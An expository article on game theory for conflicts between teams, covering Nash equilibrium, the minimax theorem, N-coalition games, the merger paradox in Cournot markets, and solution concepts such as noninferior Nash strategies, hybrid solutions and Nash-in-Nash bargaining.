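# Team-against-team conflict in game theory: cooperation within teams, competition between them

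## Players, teams and the two branches of game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. Its best-known models have two parties, each acting alone, but many real conflicts are between groups. Two airline alliances compete for the same passengers, a group of patrol boats hunts a group of smugglers, and one pair at a bridge table plays against another. Game theorists model such conflicts by dividing the players into teams and assuming that members cooperate within a team while the teams compete. Many papers call a team a "coalition" or "cluster". These hybrid models borrow most of their vocabulary from older theory about players who act alone.

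### Players, costs and equilibrium

A player is anyone or anything that makes a choice in the game, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. A strategy is a player's complete plan, which is a single action when everyone moves once and at the same time. A player's cost function gives that player's loss for every combination of everyone's strategies. Economists more often work with payoffs, which are costs with the sign reversed, so minimising a cost and maximising a payoff are the same task.

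Suppose two neighbours share a drainage ditch. Each can clear their own stretch, which takes labour worth 3, or neglect it. Each neglected stretch causes flood damage worth 2 to both neighbours. If both clear, each loses 3. If both neglect, each loses 4. If only one clears, that neighbour loses 5 (the labour plus the damage from the other stretch) and the other loses 2. This is a game because each neighbour's loss depends on both choices.

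What will they do? Neglect is cheaper for each neighbour whatever the other does: 2 against 3 if the other clears, 4 against 5 if not. So both neglect, and neither can then gain by switching alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium in just this way, as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best available against those of the others. If $f_i$ is the cost function of player $i$, $x_i$ that player's strategy and $x_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone else, then $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium when, for every player $i$,

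$$f_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \le f_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } x_i.$$

An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. An outcome is Pareto efficient (engineers sometimes write "noninferior") when no change would make some player better off without making another worse off. Mutual neglect is not Pareto efficient, because both neighbours would rather lose 3 than 4. The other three outcomes are all efficient, even the lopsided ones, where any change would hurt the neighbour who loses only 2. Efficiency is therefore a weak test of fairness, and it seldom picks out a single outcome.

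Some games have no equilibrium when each player must choose a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, every action loses to another. Players can instead use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action, and judge outcomes by their average payoff. If both players choose each action a third of the time, neither can improve their average payoff by changing strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. His proof defines an adjustment that takes any combination of mixed strategies, raises the probability of every action that would do better than the player's current mix, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. That combination is an equilibrium because no player has an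 action that would do better than their current mix.

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but a game can have several. In one of Nash's own examples, two players each gain 1 if they choose matching actions and each lose 10 if they do not. Matching on either action is an equilibrium. There is also a third, in which each player tosses a coin to choose an action and loses 4.5 on average. If the players aim for different matching equilibria, both lose 10.

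### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

This trouble disappears in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors or a bet between two people. For example, a commander might be able to guard only one of two mountain passes against a raider. If the raider attacks the first pass while it is unguarded, the raider gains 3 and the defender loses 3. If the raider attacks the second while it is unguarded, the raider gains 1 and the defender loses 1. If the pass is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything.

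If players may use only plain actions, it matters who has to commit first. A commander who openly guards the first pass loses 1 at the second, while a raider who announces a target gains 0. With mixing, the order no longer matters. If the commander guards the first pass with probability 3/4 and the raider knows these odds but not the result of the draw, a raid on the first pass gains 3 with probability 1/4 and a raid on the second gains 1 with probability 3/4, so the raider averages 3/4 either way. If the raider commits first instead, attacking the first pass with probability 1/4 and announcing the odds, the average is also 3/4, whichever pass the commander guards.

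John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is no accident. Write $A$ for the table of payoffs to the raider, $x$ for the raider's probabilities and $y$ for the commander's. The minimax theorem states that

$$\max_x \min_y \, x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x \, x^\top A y .$$

On the left, the raider commits first and the commander replies as well as possible; on the right, the order is reversed. Going first can never help, since the second mover could ignore what it has learned, and by the theorem it does not hurt either. Both sides therefore equal the same number, the value of the game, which is 3/4 in the example.

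Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), give a short proof. The player who moves second can reply with a single action, without randomising, so the first mover only has to choose probabilities that minimise the loss from the worst reply. This is a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The two players' linear programs are duals of each other, so by a standard result their optimal values are equal. Because fast algorithms exist for linear programs, the same argument gives an efficient way to compute an equilibrium.

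Two-player zero-sum games also avoid the miscoordination in Nash's example. As Iimura (2024) explains in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each strategy secures its player the best guaranteed result. If a game has several equilibria, each player can therefore take a strategy from any of them, and the resulting pair is also an equilibrium with the same payoff. Neither player needs to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind. The theorem carries over to two teams as long as each can act like one player, but Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, showed that there may be no single value when teammates have to randomise separately.

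### With and without binding agreements

The neighbours at the ditch could promise each other to clear it, but each would still save 1 by breaking the promise. Whether the promises help depends on whether they are binding, and game theory has two branches, one for each case.

Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took this approach to games with many players, studying the groups that players might form and what each group could secure for itself. Nash contrasted their theory with his own, in which each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. His became non-cooperative game theory. He described the cooperative case as one in which players may communicate and form coalitions "enforced by an umpire". The umpire might be a court, an employer or a regulator.

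The names are slightly misleading, because players in a non-cooperative game may help each other if it benefits them, and players in a cooperative game may be entirely selfish. The branches differ in what they assume about enforcement. A modeller can often move a situation from one branch to the other by including the means of enforcement in the game. If the neighbours sign a contract that imposes a fine of 2 for neglect, a neighbour who neglects while the other clears loses 4 instead of 2, and one who neglects alongside the other loses 6 instead of 4. Clearing then gives the smaller loss in both cases, so the efficient outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the new game.

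The two branches also define solutions differently. In non-cooperative theory, a solution is a set of strategies from which no player wants to deviate alone. Cooperative theory must also account for groups of players deviating together. Its central concept, the core, is the set of agreements that no group can improve on for its own members by leaving.

Team-against-team models use cooperative theory within teams and non-cooperative theory between them. This assumes that agreements can be enforced within a team but not between teams, which is more plausible in some settings than in others. A firm has employment contracts and managers to enforce cooperation among its staff, but no contract binds it to spare its competitors. Two software agents with the same owner will follow a common program. Campaign volunteers have almost no one to enforce cooperation among them, so the assumption that they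 cooperate needs a justification that the model does not provide.

### The partition as a dial

A hybrid model also needs a partition, which divides the players into teams so that each player belongs to exactly one. The modeller usually fixes the partition in advance. Changing it changes the kind of problem, even when the players, their actions and their individual costs stay the same.

In *A Unified Strategy for Solution Seeking in Graphical N-coalition Noncooperative Games*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2017) treat each team as one player in a non-cooperative game. Each team minimises the sum of its members' costs, a choice that deserves separate scrutiny. If there is only one team, the problem becomes a joint optimisation to find the actions with the smallest total cost. If every team has one member, the model is an ordinary non-cooperative game. One team with one member is a single person's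 decision problem. Their solution method covers all of these cases and the mixed ones in between.

Zhao's *The hybrid solutions of an n-person game* (1992) had proposed a similar scheme in economics. Teams of one also give the Nash equilibrium there, but a single team of all players gives the alpha core rather than a minimum of summed costs. The alpha core is the set of joint strategies from which no group could depart and be sure of making all its members better off, whatever the remaining players did. Zhao's scheme never adds one member's loss to another's. This makes it closer to the approach of Nash, who thought that assuming comparable or transferable payoffs needlessly restricted cooperative theory.

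A small market shows how much depends on the way firms are grouped into teams. Four identical firms make the same product at no cost, and if they sell $Q$ units in all, the price is $60 - Q$. Each team chooses its output to maximise its members' joint profit and splits that profit evenly. A team whose rivals sell $R$ units does best by selling $(60 - R)/2$. In equilibrium with $k$ teams, each team therefore sells $60/(k+1)$, however many members it has.

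| Teams | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms, each alone | 12 | 144 |
| One pair, two firms alone | 15 | 112.5 in the pair, 225 alone |
| Two pairs | 20 | 200 |
| Three together, one alone | 20 | 133.3 in the trio, 400 alone |
| All four together | 30 | 225 |

The table runs from ordinary competition to a joint monopoly, but the rows in between do not form a smooth path. Two competing pairs produce the same price as a trio facing a lone firm, yet the profits are divided quite differently. Cooperation can even hurt those who cooperate. When only one pair forms, its members earn less than they did when all four firms acted alone, because the pair cuts its output to raise the price and the outsiders respond by selling more. Economists call this the merger paradox. The image of a dial therefore has limits, since a modeller has to decide who cooperates with whom as well as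 how much cooperation there is.

### Early models of teams

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the first formal theory of teams in the 1950s and 1960s and collected it in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information, and places the theory between individual decision-making and game theory. The original theory had no opponent, and Ho and Sun (1974) added one in *Value of information in two-team zero-sum problems*. They solved two special cases and found that communication among teammates may not be worth having, and that decision-makers need not always want extra information. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, modeled elections as contests between a majority and a minority whose supporters each decide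 whether to bear the cost of voting. Some of their equilibria have substantial turnout even when that cost is high. In large electorates, turnout can be about twice the size of the minority when the cost is near 37% of the reward for winning. In computer science the usual starting point is *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* by von Stengel and Koller (1997), which studies teammates with identical payoffs who face a single adversary and can plan before play but cannot coordinate during it. Von Stengel and Koller proved that the plan with the best guaranteed result for such a team always forms part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026) extend the model to a team with many adversaries in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*.

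## The team as a single player with one summed cost

In the simplest hybrid model, each team acts as one player whose cost is the sum of its members' costs. Ye and colleagues call this the N-coalition noncooperative game, and other control engineers call it an "n-cluster game" or "multi-cluster game". Engineers use it for power markets and data networks, and economists had long used the same idea to study mergers.

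### The N-coalition game

There are $N$ teams, and team $i$ has $m_i$ members. Member $j$ of team $i$ chooses one number, $x_{ij}$, such as the output of a factory or the rate at which a user sends data. The list $x_i = (x_{i1}, \dots, x_{im_i})$ holds all the choices of team $i$, and $x_{-i}$ holds the choices of everyone in the other teams. Each member has a cost function $f_{ij}$, which may depend on every choice in the game. The team's cost is the sum

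$$f_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} f_{ij}(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

An equilibrium between teams is a combination of choices $x^*$ such that, for every team $i$,

$$f_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \le f_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } x_i.$$

This is Nash's inequality with a team in place of a player. Because $x_i$ lists the choices of the whole team, the condition covers moves in which several teammates change their choices together. Only the team's total cost counts, so a member may still be able to lower their own cost by departing from the team's plan, but the model assumes that nobody does.

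The formula covers the special cases from the previous section. If $N = 1$, $x_{-i}$ is empty and the inequality means only that the team's summed cost is as small as possible. If every team has one member, $f_i = f_{i1}$ and the inequality is the usual condition for a Nash equilibrium.

Some papers divide the sum by the number of members. This doesn't change any team's best choice, so the equilibria stay the same. Adding the members' costs is a stronger assumption, because it treats a loss of 1 to one member as exactly offset by a gain of 1 to another. This is reasonable for factories with one owner, but less so for members with different aims.

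Summing costs matters only if teammates affect one another's costs. Ye and colleagues draw a graph for each team, linking two members whenever one's choice affects the other's cost. If the graph splits into disconnected pieces, so does the team's problem, and the modeller can treat each piece as its own team.

### When there is exactly one equilibrium

At an equilibrium with no limits on the choices, no member can reduce the team's cost by a small change, so every derivative $\partial f_i / \partial x_{ij}$ is zero. Stacking these derivatives for all the teams gives the pseudo-gradient,

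$$P(x) = \left( \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_N}{\partial x_N} \right).$$

It is not an ordinary gradient, because each block differentiates a different team's cost. The pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone if, for any two different combinations of choices $x$ and $y$,

$$(x - y)^\top \big(P(x) - P(y)\big) > 0.$$

When play moves from $y$ to $x$, we multiply the change in each member's choice by the change in the team's marginal cost of that choice. The condition requires the sum of these products to be positive, so on balance, moving in any direction makes moving further that way less attractive. With one team, the condition means that the cost is strictly convex, so it has at most one lowest point.

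If $P$ is strictly monotone, there is at most one equilibrium. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both equilibria. Then no team can lower its cost by a permitted move away from either, so $P(x)^\top (y - x) \ge 0$ and $P(y)^\top (x - y) \ge 0$. Adding these gives $(x-y)^\top (P(x) - P(y)) \le 0$, which contradicts strict monotonicity unless $x = y$.

Strict monotonicity does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. A single decision-maker with cost $e^x$ has a strictly monotone derivative but no best choice, because a smaller $x$ is always better. Ye and colleagues assume that an equilibrium exists. Tatarenko, Zimmermann and Adamy (2021), in *Gradient Play in n-Cluster Games with Zero-Order Information*, limit each member to a closed and bounded interval of actions, and then there is exactly one equilibrium. Without such limits, a common assumption is strong monotonicity, which requires the sum above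 to be at least $\mu \lVert x - y \rVert^2$ for some fixed $\mu > 0$. Meng and Li (2020), in *On the linear convergence of distributed Nash equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games*, use it to get existence and uniqueness in a variant where teammates must all settle on the same action.

If the sum can also be zero, the game is only monotone. Smooth monotone games with bounded actions have at least one equilibrium, as *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) notes, but they may have many. These results are older than the team model. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) proved existence and uniqueness for ordinary games with suitably curved payoffs, and the proofs carry over to teams because each team counts as one player.

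Monotonicity rules out two kinds of situation. One arises inside a team. Suppose two rescue crews do well if they meet at the north gate or at the south gate, and badly if they meet halfway. Their joint cost has two valleys, and each valley can hold an equilibrium. The other is escalation between teams, where each side answers a push with a bigger one. Ye and colleagues give an example with three teams and ten members in which the key choices form a loop:

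$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} c, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2} b^2, \qquad b = a / 3.5,$$

with $a$, $b$ and $c$ belonging to three different teams. All three can be zero. They can also be 49, 14 and 98, because the square makes $c$ respond more and more strongly as $b$ grows. Both are equilibria.

In the same example, the individual costs include cubic and exponential terms, and some of these costs are not convex. The terms cancel when teammates' costs are added, so a team's cost can be convex even if its members' costs are not.

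Strong monotonicity is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary. Zimmermann, Tatarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Tracking over Directed Graphs for solving Leaderless Multi-Cluster Games*, describe it as necessary, but a lone player minimising $x^4$ has one best choice even though the gradient is not strongly monotone. Multiplying one team's cost by a positive constant can also change whether a game is strongly monotone, although it does not change the equilibria. Meng and Li therefore assume strong monotonicity for both the summed and the averaged costs.

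### A market with four firms

Four firms sell the same product. If they make $Q$ units in all, the price is $120 - Q$. A firm that makes $q$ units pays $q^2/2$ for them, so each unit costs a little more than the one before. Its cost function, in the sense of the game, is production cost minus revenue:

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2} q^2 - (120 - Q)\, q.$$

Economists call a market in which firms choose quantities a Cournot market, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed one in 1838.

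Consider a firm on its own that might sell one more unit. The sale brings in the price, $120 - Q$. It also pushes the price down by 1 on each of the $q$ units that the firm already sells, and the extra unit costs about $q$ to make. The firm stops expanding when

$$120 - Q - q - q = 0.$$

With four identical firms, $Q = 4q$, so $q = 20$. The price is 40, and each firm earns $40 \times 20 - 200 = 600$.

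Now let firms A and B form a team. An extra unit from A also lowers the price of everything that B sells, and A has to count that loss because it enters the team's cost. A's condition becomes

$$120 - Q - q_A - q_B - q_A = 0.$$

At the old outputs, the left side is $40 - 20 - 20 - 20 = -20$. The last unit that A or B makes loses the team 20, so both cut back. The condition for the outsiders, C and D, is unchanged. If A and B make $a$ each and the outsiders make $b$ each, the conditions are $5a + 2b = 120$ and $2a + 4b = 120$, which give $a = 15$ and $b = 22.5$. The price rises to 45. A and B each earn $45 \times 15 - 112.5 = 562.5$, and each outsider earns 759.4.

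The other groupings follow in the same way.

| Teams | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms, each alone | 20 | 40 | 600 |
| One pair, two firms alone | 15 in the pair, 22.5 alone | 45 | 562.5 in the pair, 759.4 alone |
| Two pairs | 17.1 | 51.4 | 734.7 |
| Three together, one alone | 13.3 in the trio, 26.7 alone | 53.3 | 622.2 in the trio, 1,066.7 alone |
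| All four together | 13.3 | 66.7 | 800 |

Each row is the only equilibrium for its grouping. Take two different combinations of outputs, and write $\Delta$ for the difference between them. With $Q_i$ for the total output of team $i$ and $q_k$ for the output of firm $k$, the monotonicity sum works out as

$$(\Delta Q)^2 + \sum_i (\Delta Q_i)^2 + \sum_k (\Delta q_k)^2,$$

which is positive however the firms are grouped. The last term comes from the rising cost of production. In a market where production costs nothing, that term disappears, and the sum is zero whenever teammates merely shift output among themselves. The equilibrium then fixes how much each team makes but not which member makes it.

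### When cooperation hurts the team

When A and B cooperate, each loses 37.5, although they could have gone on making 20 units each. This is again the merger paradox that Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) described in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*. In their 1980 working paper, *Losses from Merger*, they split the change in profit into two steps, and the same split works here.

If the outsiders stayed at 20 units each, the pair's best response would be to make 16 each, which would raise the price to 48 and each member's profit from 600 to 640. But the higher price makes further sales worthwhile for the outsiders, who expand to 22.5 each. The pair then cuts back to 15 each, which leaves each member with a profit of 562.5. Each member gains 40 from cooperating and loses 77.5 from the outsiders' response. The members cannot avoid this loss by staying at 20 each, because the pair would want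 to cut back if everyone else made 20, so the old outputs are no longer an equilibrium.

Salant and colleagues studied a market of identical firms with a constant cost per unit and a price that falls linearly as total output rises. In that market, a merger always loses money if it includes less than 80% of the firms, and a merger of two firms always loses money if there are any others. Adding partners can increase the loss at first. With twelve firms, for example, a merger of seven loses more than any smaller merger. Even a merger of 98% of the firms can lose money if the industry is large enough, though a merger of all the firms is always profitable.

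The paradox is weaker when each extra unit costs more to produce than the last. A team with several plants can then make a given output at lower cost than a single firm, and outsiders expand less because their extra units become more expensive to make. In the table above, three firms out of four gain by cooperating (622.2 against 600), though they are only 75% of the market. In the previous section's market, which had no production costs, three firms out of four lost by cooperating.

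When the four firms form two pairs, each firm earns 734.7. If one pair splits up, its former members earn 759.4 each, while the firms in the remaining pair drop to 562.5 each. The remaining pair would then also do better to split, because all four firms would earn 600. So each pair prefers to split whatever the other does, but every firm is worse off when both split than when both stay together, as in the drainage ditch example. A pair gains from splitting only if the other pair notices and, facing two more aggressive rivals, cuts its output from 17.1 units per firm to 15. If the other pair kept producing 17.1 units per firm, the firms that split would earn only about 689 each.

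A profitable merger can also fail to form. A trio improves on 600, but the firm left outside earns 1,066.7, so every firm would rather be the outsider. Lindqvist and Stennek (2005), in *The Insiders' Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory and found support for it, as profitable mergers did fail because firms earned more by staying out. Concerns about fairness also hindered mergers that required an unequal split.

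Laboratory evidence gives less support to the merger paradox itself. In *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail*, Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007) ran markets with three or four firms, two of which merged. Total output was close to the Cournot prediction. However, the merged firms produced significantly more than their competitors, although the theory predicts that they cut back, and the mergers were not unprofitable. Huck and colleagues explain this by aspiration levels, the profits that participants aimed for. If they are right, people do not fully reoptimise as the team model assumes.

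Salant and colleagues argued in 1980 that either firms do not always behave as Cournot supposed, or some mergers lose money, or the losing mergers never happen. They sketched a model of the last case, in which executives decide which firms merge, knowing that managers will then choose outputs as Cournot supposed. The N-coalition game covers only the managers' stage, because its teams are fixed before it starts.

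Whether cooperating helps or hurts a team also depends on how its rivals respond, which varies with the kind of competition. In a Cournot market, when a team cuts its output, its rivals produce more, which hurts the team. When firms sell differing products and compete on price, rivals usually respond to a team's higher prices by raising their own, which helps the team.

### Games in which only the total matters

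In the four-firm market, the other firms' output affects a firm only through the total that all the firms make. A game with this property is called an aggregative game. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out the version with teams in *Gradient-extrapolation-based distributed mirror descent algorithm for multi-cluster aggregative games*. Member $j$ of a team has a cost $f_j(x_j, \psi)$, where $x_j$ is the member's own choice and $\psi$ is the sum of the choices of all players on every team.

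The derivative of the team's cost with respect to member $j$'s choice then has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_j} + \sum_{k \in \text{team}} \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \psi}.$$

The first term is the direct effect on the member, and the sum is the effect on the whole team through the total. In the market, the direct part is $q_j - (120 - Q)$, and the sum is the team's combined output, since each unit the team sells loses 1 when the price drops by 1. Setting the expression to zero gives back the conditions for A and for C. Teammates and rivals affect the price equally, but a member counts only the losses of its own team.

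This structure makes large games easy to solve. If a firm belongs to a team of $m$, its condition is that $m + 1$ times its own output equals the price $p$, so it makes $p/(m+1)$ units. Adding up the supply of all the teams and substituting it into $p = 120 - Q$ gives

$$p = \frac{120}{1 + \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m_i + 1}}.$$

For two pairs, the sum is 4/3 and the price is 51.4, as in the table. The calculation is no harder for a thousand firms than for four, because it depends on their behaviour only through a single number.

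Zhu and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists if each member has a closed, bounded and convex set of options and a cost that is convex in the team's choices. They list only four earlier studies of aggregative games between teams, the oldest from 2021. The model does not cover conflicts in which it matters who does what to whom. For example, a patrol boat chasing one particular smuggler needs to know more than the fleet's total speed.

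Economists also use aggregates to study mergers. *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke and Schutz, 2025) covers price competition among firms with any mix of products and gives conditions under which a merger benefits consumers. In *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition*, Reisinger and Zenger found that in Cournot markets with constant unit costs, a merger's effect on price depends only on the number of firms and the market share of the smaller merging firm. The usual measures of concentration can mislead because they also depend on how the other firms divide the rest of the market.

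### Power markets and data networks

Engineers mostly apply the model to systems whose parts have different owners. Zimmermann and colleagues describe microgrids, small local power networks, that compete over the price of energy from a central plant. The members of each microgrid jointly plan how much energy each one generates or receives. Many engineers solve the pricing and planning problems one after the other. Combining them in one game gives an answer that suits both levels at once, which Zimmermann and colleagues expect to be more efficient.

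Tatarenko and colleagues use a larger version of the four-firm market. Two companies own four factories each, and the price is 250 minus total supply. Every factory has its own cost curve and output limit. In equilibrium, two of the second company's factories run at full capacity, so the equilibrium condition must allow nonzero derivatives at a limit. Reaching that equilibrium when no factory knows its own cost formula is a separate, algorithmic problem.

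In Ye and colleagues' model of a wireless network, each user chooses how much data to send along a fixed path. A user's cost rises steeply as the links on the path fill up. Sending more data also lowers the cost, but by less for each additional unit. In their simulation, every link has a capacity of 20, and the ten users form teams of one, three and six. At the unique equilibrium, the lone user sends 12.63, while flows in the largest team range from 2.03 to 10.16. Minimizing a team's summed cost does not require treating its members equally, so a user may send much less if that frees capacity for its teammates.

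The modellers chose the figures in these simulations rather than measuring them. The simulations show that the equations have sensible solutions, but not whether real power companies or network users behave as summed-cost teams. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Open Multi-Coalition Games* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of fixed teams. It allows members and whole teams to join or leave, as when a company brings a power plant into the market or withdraws one. Each change starts a new game with its own equilibrium, which holds until the next change. The model takes these changes as inputs, so it does not cover a pair that dissolves because splitting is advantageous.

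## Teams whose members have different interests

Adding the members' costs into a single team cost suits factories with one owner. Members with their own aims may rank the team's plans differently, so "cooperating" needs a more exact definition. Theorists have proposed several, which differ mainly in what a dissatisfied member can do: accept the plan, leave with some of the others, threaten to leave in order to bargain for more, or secretly depart from the plan.

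### Efficient plans and a leader to choose among them

At the least, a cooperating team should not pass up a change that would help one member and hurt nobody. Yong Liu and Marwan Simaan, two control engineers, built a solution on this requirement in *Noninferior Nash strategies for multi-team systems* (2004). In the notation of the N-coalition game, a combination of plans $x^*$ is a noninferior Nash strategy if no team $i$ has another plan $x_i$ with

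$$f_{ij}(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \le f_{ij}(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every member } j$$

and a strict inequality for at least one member. Each team's plan is then Pareto efficient for its own members, given what the other teams do. If every team has one member, this is Nash's condition again.

As with the drainage ditch, a team usually has many efficient plans. Suppose two teammates live at opposite ends of a 10 km road and must share a depot on it. Each one's cost is the square of their distance to the depot. Moving the depot always brings it closer to one of them and farther from the other, so every point on the road is efficient.

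To list the efficient plans, Liu and Simaan give each member a weight and minimise the weighted sum of the members' costs. Any minimum with positive weights is efficient, because a change that helped one member and hurt nobody would lower the sum. If the costs are convex, the method also gives every efficient plan, as long as some weights may be zero. In the depot example, a weight of $w$ on the first member and $1-w$ on the second puts the depot $10(1-w)$ km from the first. Equal weights give the summed cost of the N-coalition game, which is one choice among infinitely many. The choice of weights also affects the other teams, because they respond to the resulting plan.

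Weighted sums can miss efficient plans when costs are not convex. If a team's three possible plans cost its two members 0 and 10, 6 and 6, or 10 and 0, the even plan is efficient. Yet for any weights that sum to 1, the even plan has a weighted cost of 6, while one of the lopsided plans has a weighted cost of 5 or less. In *On multi-team games* (2006), Ahmed, Hegazi and colleagues extended Liu and Simaan's theory from convex one-shot games to non-convex games and games that unfold over time. They studied team versions of the Cournot market, the prisoner's dilemma and Hawk-Dove, the biologists' name for the game of chicken.

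Liu and Simaan deal with the surplus of solutions by giving each team a leader, who has their own objective and picks the weights. *Competitive Team Strategies for Routing Control in Parallel-Link Communication Networks* (2005) works through an example in which two organisations, H and T, send data over the same two links, a slow one with capacity 3 and a fast one with capacity 6. Each organisation has two users, who split their traffic between the links and want a short average delay. The delay on a link is 1 divided by its spare capacity. H's manager wants as much of H's traffic as possible on the fast link. T's manager wants a low bill, and pays 10 per unit on the slow link and 30 on the fast one. The managers play a game in which each chooses the weights for their team, and the Nash equilibrium of that game selects one noninferior Nash strategy.

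| User | Traffic | Delay if all four users act alone | Delay with teams and managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 0.542 | 0.675 |
| H2 | 3 | 0.557 | 0.455 |
| T1 | 0.5 | 0.519 | 0.455 |
| T2 | 1 | 0.542 | 0.769 |

Both managers do better than they would if the users ignored their teams. H moves 3.3 units over the fast link instead of 2.78, and T's bill falls from 40 to 25. Liu and Simaan conclude that the method improves network performance, but H1 and T2 wait considerably longer. If the other three users kept to the plan, H1 could cut its delay to about 0.56 by sending about a third of its traffic over the slow link instead of 70%.

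A noninferior Nash strategy does not guard against this, so the manager must have the power to give orders. Liu's dissertation, *Nash-Based Strategies for the Control of Extended Complex Systems*, applies the method to a military air operation, where that assumption is reasonable, but it is a poor assumption for an alliance of independent firms.

### Plans that no subgroup would leave

Members who can leave will judge a plan by what they could get without it. Suppose a team of three has two plans. One gives the members 8, 1 and 1, and the other gives them 4, 3 and 3. Both are efficient, since switching between them always hurts someone. But if the second and third members can secure 2 each by acting as a pair, whatever the first member does, they will reject the plan that gives them 1 each.

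Zhao's hybrid solution, introduced in *The hybrid solutions of an n-person game*, rules out such plans. When the strategies of all the other teams are held fixed, the members of one team face a smaller game among themselves. A combination of strategies is a hybrid solution if every team's joint strategy lies in the core of its smaller game. The core here is the alpha core, so a subgroup breaks away only if all its members are sure to gain.

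As in a Nash equilibrium, every team's solution has to hold at once, because each team's internal game depends on the other teams' strategies. Zhao proved that a hybrid solution exists for any division into teams under two conditions. Each player's set of strategies must be compact and convex, which roughly means that it includes its limits and has no gaps. Each player's payoff must also be continuous in everyone's strategies and quasi-concave in the strategies of that player's own team. Quasi-concavity means that a compromise between two joint plans is never worse for the player than the worse of the two. The rescue crews in the previous section violate this condition because they do well at either gate and badly halfway between them. Nash's existence theorem and Herbert Scarf's theorem on the alpha core are the two extreme cases of Zhao's result.

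The hybrid solution oddly assumes that a breakaway group expects the worst from the teammates it left, even a response that would hurt those teammates too, but no reaction from rival teams, whose strategies are constants in the internal game. Expecting the worst from teammates makes leaving unattractive, so the solution tends to admit many plans. The assumption about rivals is also hard to defend in a market, where, as the four-firm example showed, outsiders change their output when a team changes its own.

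The core can also include a plan that pays two teammates 5 and 5 when another plan would pay them 5 and 6, because the switch does not make both of them better off. Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït (2022), in *On the strong hybrid solution of an n-person game*, rule out such plans by requiring each team's plan to be strongly Pareto efficient, so that no change helps one member without hurting another. They prove that a strong hybrid solution exists if preferences are "partially quasi-transferable". Some ability to transfer benefits helps because a member who gains from a change that hurts nobody can pass a little of the gain to each teammate. The change then helps everyone, and the ordinary core already excludes any plan that could be changed to benefit everyone.

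### Bargaining under the threat of a split

Neither efficiency nor the core determines how a team divides its gains. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, add a rule for dividing them and let everyone adjust after a team splits up. Their rule extends Nash's 1950 solution for two people bargaining over a surplus. The two choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if they never agreed. If they are dividing 10 and would get nothing without an agreement, they take 5 each. If the first would get 4 without an agreement and the second still nothing, the product is $(x_1 - 4)(10 - x_1)$, and the first takes 7.

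Vohra and Ray show that an option to leave works differently. If the first bargainer gets nothing while the talks last but could leave and earn 4, the division stays at 5 each, because 5 is better than 4. If leaving would earn 6, the first gets 6 and the other 4. An outside option therefore matters only when it is better than the deal the bargainer would get without it. The same holds for a subgroup that could leave together. Its threat limits the possible deals, but the bargainers don't subtract what it could earn from the total before dividing the rest.

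A team $S$ facing rivals who play $a_{-S}$ therefore chooses the joint action $a_S$ that maximises

$$\prod_{i \in S} u_i(a_S, a_{-S})^{\gamma_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff of member $i$, measured from zero when there is no agreement, and $\gamma_i$ is that member's bargaining strength. The team may only choose actions that no subgroup would reject in favour of leaving. If every team does this at the same time, the result is a Nash-in-Nash equilibrium, with Nash's bargaining solution inside the teams and Nash's equilibrium between them. Economists already used the name for models of firms that bargain in pairs, where the only threat is that one party leaves.

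What a subgroup can expect after leaving its team depends on whether the remaining teams will hold together. Vohra and Ray start with the division in which everyone is alone, where the outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and call it viable. Next they consider divisions with a single pair, which is viable if it can find a plan that gives each member at least what that member would get when everyone is alone. They then move on to larger teams, using the results for smaller ones as threats. If a breakaway would lead to a division that is not viable, the members foresee this and expect the largest viable teams instead. A division is viable if every team in it can find a plan that withstands all these threats, and the theory predicts the viable divisions with the largest teams.

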